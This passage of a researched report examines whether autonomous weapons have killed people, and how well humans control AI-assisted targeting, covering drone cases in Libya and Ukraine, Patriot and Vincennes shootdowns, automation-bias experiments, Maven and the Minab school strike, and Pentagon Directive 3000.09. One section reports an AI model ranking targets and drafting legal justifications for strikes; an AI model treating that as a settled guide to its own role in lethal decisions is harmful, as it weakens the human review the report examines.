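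Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. But Meduza points out that the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The link between that drone and the two the reporters saw depends on the word of Ukrainian officials, who are well placed to know but also have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

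The investigators believe that an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then looked for propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks. So neither a person nor the software had selected the three people it killed. A piloted drone might have hit the same building, but a pilot would at least have had a chance to see people there and turn away.

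Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians. It is the best-supported of the recent cases if her claim is taken literally, but the claim does not establish that software picked out a person to kill.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said Ukraine is doing the same in Russian-occupied Crimea. By late August nobody had reported deaths from the Ukrainian tests.

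### A gun that malfunctioned

In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers. No human had chosen those soldiers as targets, and writers on autonomous weapons often cite the accident. But there is no sign that the gun had matched them to a target profile, such as that of an aircraft. It kept firing when it should not have, as a rifle can if a part breaks.

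The accident raises concerns about the mechanical and electronic safety of automatic guns, not about whether software can recognise the right target. Counting it as an autonomous attack would inflate the number of recorded attacks. The American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 raise a different problem, because their crews were supervising them.

The table gives the answers for all seven cases.

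| Case | Could it choose its own target? | Was that mode on? | Did anyone die? | Who says so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Yes, according to STM's advertising | Unknown; STM denies it | No death attributed to it | UN Panel of Experts on Libya, partly from confidential sources |
| Drones and loitering munitions, Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | The Harop could, against air defences | Unknown | No death tied to that mode | Rumours in the press |
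| Saker Scout, Ukraine, 2023 | Possibly | Claimed, without details | Claimed, without details | Earlier reports repeated by andmagazine |
| Ten quadcopters, Ukraine, 2024 | Yes, if the account is true | Yes, if the account is true | Russian soldiers, if the account is true | One drone maker, speaking to New Scientist |
| V2U, Ukraine | Very probably | Probably, since it seems to have no control link | No particular death reported | Ukrainian specialists who examined wreckage |
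| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Probably, among objects at the site | Probably | Three civilians, none of whom the software had selected | Ukrainian officials and experts, through the New York Times |
| Anti-aircraft gun, South Africa, 2007 | Not relevant to what happened | No; it malfunctioned | Nine soldiers | Not in dispute |

### Why proof is rare

An attack in autonomous mode looks the same from the ground as any other. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that people watching the Kargu-2 drones could hardly have told whether an operator was connected to them. The difference may be a single software setting, and the explosion usually destroys the computer that stored it.

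Wreckage can show that a drone had neither an antenna nor a fibre, and so could not have received a last-minute human approval. If the computer survives, its code may show whether the software could recognise targets, though UNIDIR warns that examining a weapon's insides won't always reveal what it can do. To show that the software selected the target in a particular attack, investigators would need a record of what it detected, which object it picked and when. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions such a record from Zaporizhzhia.

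Most drones in service have an antenna, which makes it harder to tell whether a person was controlling them than it is with the Molniya. A drone that can work with or without a pilot carries the same parts in both modes. If someone recovered an intact Kargu-2 from the Libyan desert, its radio would show only that an operator could have been in control.

Autonomous attacks also remove the usual record of drone warfare, the pilot's video. Armies publish this footage, and analysts use it to work out what a drone hit and where, but a drone without a link to its operator sends none. In the 2024 test, if it happened as described, even the people who launched the drones could not watch the attack.

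The people who do know have reasons to mislead. UNIDIR thinks defence contractors' claims about artificial intelligence are often about as credible as a malign actor's assurance that humans stay in control. Companies benefit from sounding advanced to buyers and restrained to the UN, as STM's advertising and later denial illustrate. Armies don't want to reveal a capability to the enemy or admit using a weapon that may be unlawful. The public learned of the Ukrainian test only two years later, because someone in the industry talked about it.

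A lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that no such attacks have happened. If an army used a drone's autonomous mode ten times in a year and the drones exploded properly, outsiders might never learn of any of those attacks. The Zaporizhzhia attack came to light partly because some of its drones failed to detonate. Because other attacks may have gone unreported, the table can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

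### How much of the dispute is about words?

Under a broad definition, autonomous weapons have already killed people no human had chosen. The ICRC's definition includes mines, which have killed such people for more than a century. The experts quoted by DPA would not deny that, so they must have had something narrower in mind.

The Harpy is a better test than the Kargu-2 of what people mean when they say that autonomous weapons have not been used. 24 Chasa describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that can recognise and track targets and carry out lethal attacks by themselves. The Harpy does this with radars, whose crews could be killed in an attack. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed a Harpy among the weapons transferred to the government side in 2020, although that entry records a delivery, not an attack. The original Harpy fits the US definition more clearly than the Kargu-2 does,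 but the Kargu-2 made headlines. People who say that autonomous weapons have not been used presumably leave out older weapons that follow fixed rules and attack only military equipment.

GIGA states that autonomous weapons have already been heavily deployed in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan. But its examples of existing autonomous weapons include the Switchblade and the Shahed-136, which it classifies as having a human in the loop. If weapons that need human approval count as autonomous, deployment has certainly been heavy. GIGA's list also includes the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, an American cluster bomb whose submunitions detect the heat of vehicles. No person selects the vehicle each submunition hits, but if a pilot drops the bomb on a particular column of vehicles, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the US definition.

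At Zaporizhzhia, both the definition and the facts are in doubt. If the operator's instruction was to hit the propane tanks at one particular petrol station, a person had selected a specific group of objects, and the drone was semi-autonomous under the US definition, even if its software picked the tank. If the instruction was to hit any propane tank in that part of the city, the drone was autonomous. The Insider reports that operators directed it to "a specific gas station", while IBTimes Australia writes of "the general vicinity" of the station. The classification could depend on which description is accurate, and that could be confirmed only from the drone's programming or by the people who launched it. The difference matters less under the ICRC's definition, because in both versions the software was to attack whatever matched a general profile of a propane tank.

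More facts about the Libya case would settle most of what people care about. If a log showed that a Kargu-2 had found a lorry and dived on it without approval, the attack would count as autonomous under the US definition. UNIDIR is less sure that such information would help. It argues that a drone which merely locks on to moving objects resembles older heat-seeking missiles, and that programming the mission is itself a form of human control. That objection concerns how sophisticated a machine must be to count as "autonomous", and doesn't address whether anyone chose the people in the lorry.

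That narrower question depends more on missing facts than on definitions. The 2024 test is the only drone attack examined here for which a named person has claimed in detail that software found soldiers and killed them without anyone choosing them. Whoever flew the inspection drones over the area afterwards could support or undermine that claim by releasing the footage.

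## Does a person who approves or supervises an attack really control it?

In most of the attacks described so far, a person chose the target, approved it or could have stopped the weapon. Governments cite this involvement as evidence that humans remain in control, but a person who cannot intervene effectively has little control over the attack.

### What control requires

Suppose an officer's screen shows a building marked as an enemy headquarters, with a button that approves a strike. To control the attack, the officer needs information from a source other than the system that marked the building, such as a recent photograph or a report from someone who knows the street. Without it, the officer can only repeat the system's conclusion. The officer also needs time to use this information, the skill to notice when something does not fit, and the power to refuse. A "reject" button does not provide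 that power if superiors punish officers who slow down strikes, or if rejecting a real warning means the officer's own unit will be hit.

*Beyond Automation*, a paper on AI in medicine, arrives at much the same list for doctors who supervise software.

Independent information is probably the hardest of these to provide. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* that operators surrounded by screens come to rely on whatever the software shows them, often without understanding how the software produced it.

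People who supervise a machine can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Too much trust contributed to the deaths of allied airmen in 2003. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Too little trust contributed to the destruction of an airliner in 1988.

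### The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews mainly watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that a missile was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification query by radio and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

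The computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an answer to the query. The missing answer had therefore helped to produce the symbol and could not serve as separate evidence that the symbol was right. The Tornado most likely failed to answer because of a power failure in its identification equipment, which the airmen didn't know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

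The British inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with a wider view of the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The crew was also poorly prepared to doubt the computer. The US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on general threats, not on the missiles Iraq was known to have or on recognising false alarms. The computer's criteria were also general, covering so many of the world's anti-radiation missiles that a descending Tornado could meet them. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles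 for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

The crew followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known that, and if the symbol had been right, waiting might have killed them. They had the formal power to refuse to fire, but they had a minute to decide and almost no reason to refuse.

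Another Patriot battery shot down an American fighter after the system classified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But the board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a tiny error rate was likely to produce false targets. Software that looks for tanks has the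 same problem in heavy civilian traffic. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. Telling the crews to be more careful would not have given them better information about what was in the air.

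### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards the ship.

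The instruments showed information that could have corrected the crew's mistake. Automation bias cannot explain the attack, because a crew that believed its instruments would have had good reason to hold fire.

The *Vincennes* incident shows that adding a person to a process does not always make it safer. It doesn't show that the Navy should have left the decision to Aegis, because recording an aircraft's height correctly is much easier than deciding whether to shoot at it, and the incident doesn't show what Aegis would have done by itself. Crews need to know when their computers are likely to be right. Training Patriot crews to doubt theirs might have saved the Tornado, but more doubt would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*.

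### What experiments have found

Accidents show that people can trust a machine too much or too little, but not how often they do. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure this by giving people a task, letting them answer, and then offering advice that is sometimes wrong.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told participants that they were controlling an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers reminded them that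 mistakes could kill children.

The robot disagreed with the participant at random half of the time, whatever the right answer was. In the laboratory experiment, whether the robot was physically present or projected on a screen made no clear difference to how much people followed it. The online experiment compared a humanlike robot with two more machine-like ones.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
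|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants deferred to the robot most when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept it. Changing their answer did not make them more confident, so they seem to have followed the robot while still doubting that it was right.

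The experiment shows how easily advice can sway uncertain people, but it probably exaggerates the danger for a trained officer with good information. Participants could not look at the symbol again, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been correct, so they could not check the robot's advice or learn that it was worthless. If they believed the robot had the better memory, following it was reasonable. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so the results don't show whether people trust robots more than they would trust a colleague. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend repeating the research with soldiers.

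*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared advice from an AI with advice from a human analyst. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's from features such as its wings and tail. After five practice attempts, they completed ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either the AI or the human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and randomly varied whether its advice was right.

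People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. They did so more often in harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice. An AI still in training persuaded them more often than a human still in training. But they did not simply prefer machines, since a thoroughly trained human persuaded them slightly more often than a thoroughly tested AI.

People with some knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but they measured how often people changed their answers, not whether the changes were mistakes. Someone who ignored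 all advice, including correct advice, would have the lowest rate. Participants also identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as thoroughly tested rather than still in training. The description made almost no difference to civilians.

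This is some of the best evidence that future officers may resist automation bias better than civilians do, although none of the cadets had to decide under fire. It is weaker evidence that their training is the reason, because the cadets volunteered, knew more about AI than the civilians and took part in 2025, three years after them. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for civilians, but the estimates adjust for this difference.

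The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that the cadets' training had not reduced algorithm aversion. This figure may be much too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 519 trials with advice. The study counts 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, many of the "rejections" were people keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

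Better software may also make its remaining errors harder to catch. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it.

Soldiers may be more sceptical of a computer's advice when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who received advice from a robot often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following the advice blindly. But participants were explaining their own decisions, and people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. Deciding whether an attack is justified is also a different task from deciding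 whether a shape on a screen is a missile.

### Lavender, Gospel and the time spent on each target

A Patriot crew usually judges one object at a time. Targeting decision-support systems can give officers hundreds of proposed targets, and checking each one becomes routine.

In the war in Gaza, the Israeli army used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected fighters. In April 2024, Israeli journalists citing intelligence officers reported that officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before authorising an attack. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said its software was a tool for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target was lawful.

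Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They argue, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, that how the army used Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders would accept.

If they are right, the time spent on each name mattered, but so did the commanders' decision about how sure the army had to be before it treated someone as a target. Suppose a system lists 1,000 people and is right about 90 per cent of them. The other 100 should not be on the list. Officers might remove most of them by consulting other sources, but almost none if they only confirm that the system's own file looks complete, even if they spend ten minutes on each name.

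To judge how much control the officers had, outsiders would therefore need to know more than the disputed number of seconds spent on each name. They would also need to know which sources the officers consulted and how many names they rejected, and neither the allegations nor the army's denial includes that information.

### Maven in the Iran war

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons to use against them. It also contains Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

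Giving lawyers a drafted argument that a strike is lawful could save them time, but it might also weaken their review. They would have to find what is missing from the argument instead of working out from the facts whether the strike is lawful, and they may have only the data the argument was based on.

Kahn and colleagues cite research on an American army corps in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 presumably did work that software can do better. But some may also have noticed mistakes, and a smaller team has fewer chances to do so.

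American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Military Times writes that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

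If exercising that authority meant spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, it would take 500 hours of work, so a team would need roughly 42 people on 12-hour shifts to finish in a day. A team of 20 would have about 14 minutes per target. Reviewers may have had more time than this, because Central Command reviewed targets before the war began, but it has not said how many people did so or for how long.

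### What is known about software and the Minab school

On the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian and UN officials initially counted at least 168 dead, and a UN mission later reported 157. According to most reports, around 120 of the dead were children.

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October 2026, so its findings are known only through officials who described them to reporters. They said the American target database still listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The building had once stood inside the Guards' compound, but a wall had separated it from the base since at least 2016, and it had become a school with a playground and its own website. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected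 to the target database. Reviewers examined the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

The software's role is less clear from the officials' accounts. Maven was working with the outdated record. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Central Command's staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

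The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school, or that Maven malfunctioned. David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a human made the final decision, though this is not a finding of the inquiry. Former military officials have said that humans, not AI, were to blame.

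Even if a human made the final decision, that person may not have really controlled the attack. An officer who looked up the site in the target database would have found the same false entry that Maven used. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check other sources, such as a new satellite image or the school's website.

If staff did expect Maven to warn them about old intelligence, they took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was current. This is one kind of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine doesn't flag it. The experiments with cadets and civilians tested only the other kind, in which people follow wrong advice, so they cannot show how common this mistake is.

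### Which measures would help?

*Targeting Overhaul* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command tightened its targeting procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Some targeting experts also want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. This could catch a school that a military database lists as a base, because the map is a separate source. But Central Command has published no results, and staff could come to rely on the new check as they reportedly relied on Maven. The software would be safer if it showed which sources it had compared and how old they were, so that staff could tell whether it had found no problem or had no recent sources to check.

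The US military has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it before the strikes on Iran. Making vetting compulsory would be a simple reform, but reviewers had already looked at the Minab building several times without correcting the record.

The West Point results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, but a better test would randomly assign some soldiers to a course and compare them with others who had not yet taken it. Practice with false alarms, which the Patriot crews lacked, is probably the most useful training. General warnings may do less. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduce the bias people pick up from an AI, but most participants in Holbrook's experiments followed the robot even though it told them it could be wrong.

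Another proposal is to make people think before they see the machine's advice, or to show the advice only if they ask. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and they still changed it most of the time. Deciding first probably helps mainly when people have evidence they can re-examine.

According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's screens presented the computer's conclusions as icons. A missile icon looks the same whether the object barely meets the criteria or matches them perfectly. A display could instead show the uncertainty, including how well the object matched, what else it might be and which information was missing. For the Tornado, it might have shown that the object was also consistent with a descending aircraft and that the battery had not loaded one set of identification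 codes.

The evidence for such displays is indirect. Cadets responded sensibly to a sentence about how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, but the civilians of the same age mostly ignored it. Neither group saw a measure of uncertainty that changed from one aircraft to the next. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite also suggests that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, and that designs work best when they lead people to check the answer themselves.

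A commander could cap the number of strikes a team approves in an hour, or require a minimum time for each. The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case in which a delay would probably have prevented deaths. The experiments offer only weak support for such limits. Horowitz and Kahn found that people relied on advice more in harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure is unclear. Such limits suit planned strikes on buildings much better than self-defence, where a delay can be fatal.

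There is even less evidence on how to protect a person's power to refuse a strike. None of these experiments put participants under a superior who wanted the strike to go ahead, and none held them responsible for a target that escaped. An army could study this in exercises by adding false targets to the lists its officers review, varying the pressure from commanders, and counting how many false targets the officers reject.

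## What human decision do armed forces' own rules require?

The officers who approved strikes in the war against Iran followed procedures that their own command could tighten or relax. The Pentagon also has a standing policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which applies to all the services. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require anyone to approve each attack, though journalists often describe it as requiring a person to control every weapon.

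The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted it, considers the January 2023 revision its first major update. The revision responded to changes in technology, the department and the security environment but left the core of the policy unchanged, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

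Suppose the US Army wanted to buy the radar-seeking munition from the desert example, in a version that attacks any radar of a listed type and has no radio link. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the design would have to meet the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The munition would have to be tested in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts to it. The munition would also have to complete its attack within the time and area its users intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Because it has no radio link, it would have to break off.

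Because this munition selects its own targets, senior officials would also have to approve it twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. They also check that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman review it again. By then, the weapon must have been tested under realistic conditions, its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or use that could make it fail.

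These rules cover three of the five points of human decision: defining the targets, activating the weapon, and limiting its area and time. They do not require a person to approve each attack, and they are less clear on whether a person must be able to stop one. One of the directive's ethical principles for AI calls for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, but its definition of an autonomous weapon also covers weapons that no operator can override. The Army could argue that a munition that breaks off an attack by itself is safe enough, and the reviewers would have to decide whether they agreed.

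In practice, "appropriate" means what three senior officials accept for a particular weapon. They can accept a weapon that sometimes makes mistakes. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

Many weapons never go before these officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to select targets themselves. Supervised weapons that target only "materiel", meaning equipment and not people, are exempt when they defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against attacks that leave little time or arrive in large numbers. They are also exempt when they defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Devices that act on equipment without lethal or physical force are exempt too. All exempt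 weapons still need testing and a legal review.

The table applies the directive's wording to weapons like those in earlier sections. These are not official classifications.

| Weapon and use | Who or what selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a lorry its pilot marked | Pilot | No |
| Drone that can also search for lorries by itself | Pilot or software, depending on the mode | Yes, even if units usually mark targets by hand |
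| Ship's gun firing automatically at missiles | Software, under supervision | No |
| Turret firing automatically at a wave of drones attacking a base | Software, under supervision | No |
| The same turret firing automatically at people | Software, under supervision | Yes |
| Munition that attacks any radar of a listed type | Software | Yes |

The row on automatic fire at people describes a requirement for approval, not a ban. Under the directive, senior officials must first approve a weapon that selects people as targets.

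The exemption for supervised weapons requires only that an operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may be well after the first shot. A sailor with a few seconds to recognise a friendly aircraft could count as a supervisor under this definition.

The armed service that develops a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review. If the service considers the weapon exempt, department guidance must require it to record why, and an internal working group can advise on difficult cases when asked. Whether a weapon needs the senior officials' consent depends largely on its intended use. A service that bought a turret like Bullfrog to use with an operator approving every target would not need their consent. If a later version of the software let the gun fire by itself at drones attacking a base, the weapon would become autonomous but would probably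 still be exempt. If the new version fired by itself at people, the service would have to submit it for review, and commanders could not use it that way in the meantime. The directive therefore addresses the risk that a software update removes human approval, but only if the service reports the change.

Outsiders can hardly tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review created by the 2012 directive. When campaigners asked a Pentagon official about this in January 2023, he said he could not comment on individual weapons. Every weapon until then may have been exempt or never got far enough to need approval, or the Pentagon may have reviewed some in secret.

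In the defence act for 2025, Congress required an annual report to its defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens, according to AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. These laws help legislators notice if waivers are becoming routine, but they do not guarantee that the public will find out.

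### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive governs weapons, while a separate publication, the joint targeting doctrine, describes how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition of the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders know about the new text from a Bloomberg report, which NDTV republished.

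The new edition describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates each action. Its chapter on the future predicts that AI will initiate actions while humans monitor it. The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg calls this the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions.

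That is a fair reading of the chapter's direction, but the doctrine gives no new permission to use autonomous weapons, which the directive already allowed. The word "actions" is also broad. It could cover an AI sending a reconnaissance drone for a second look or launching a missile, and human monitoring would matter far more for the missile.

Other passages are more cautious. According to the doctrine, relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines. The document does not supply them, so it leaves unclear which attacks need a person's approval and which need only a person watching. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. An officer could therefore cite the document for or against more automation.

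### The update due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers AI throughout the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as shifting priority from governance to speed.

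No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but the defence act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. The 2023 text is the latest known version, but it may no longer be in force.

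The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not mention approval of each attack or repeat the phrase about appropriate human judgment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. An automatic weapon with a person watching it could meet that definition. A munition that searches for six hours could meet the chain-of-command requirement if an authorised commander had released it.

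A new text could also keep the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still change a great deal. The Pentagon could widen the exemptions, drop one of the two reviews, make waivers easier to get or shorten the tests. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks to American troops and their allies if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Those risks are real, as Patriot crews showed when they shot down airmen on their own side in 2003. Tan argues that the directive's definitions need an update but not an overhaul.

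### A new command and the defence bill

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would build and provide robotic and autonomous equipment for all the services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

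The command does not exist yet. A planning team called Project Agincourt intends it to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and that a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says instead that the president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress afterwards, though the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. In a memo of 30 November, the project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

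These plans don't change what a person must decide before an attack, and much of the equipment will be drones that people steer. The plans could still strain the rules, because reviewers would have more weapons to review and developers would be in a greater hurry. The Army has already ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review.

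The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require that human operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons. This would put part of the Pentagon's policy into law, so a defence secretary could no longer change it without Congress. Section 917 of the bill would also create a robotic and autonomous systems command much like Hegseth's, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. That authority could speed up useful weapons, but it would also let the organisation responsible for getting them to the troops help judge whether they are ready. Section 917 was only in the Senate's version that autumn, and Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to Price (2026), in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

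### What auditors found

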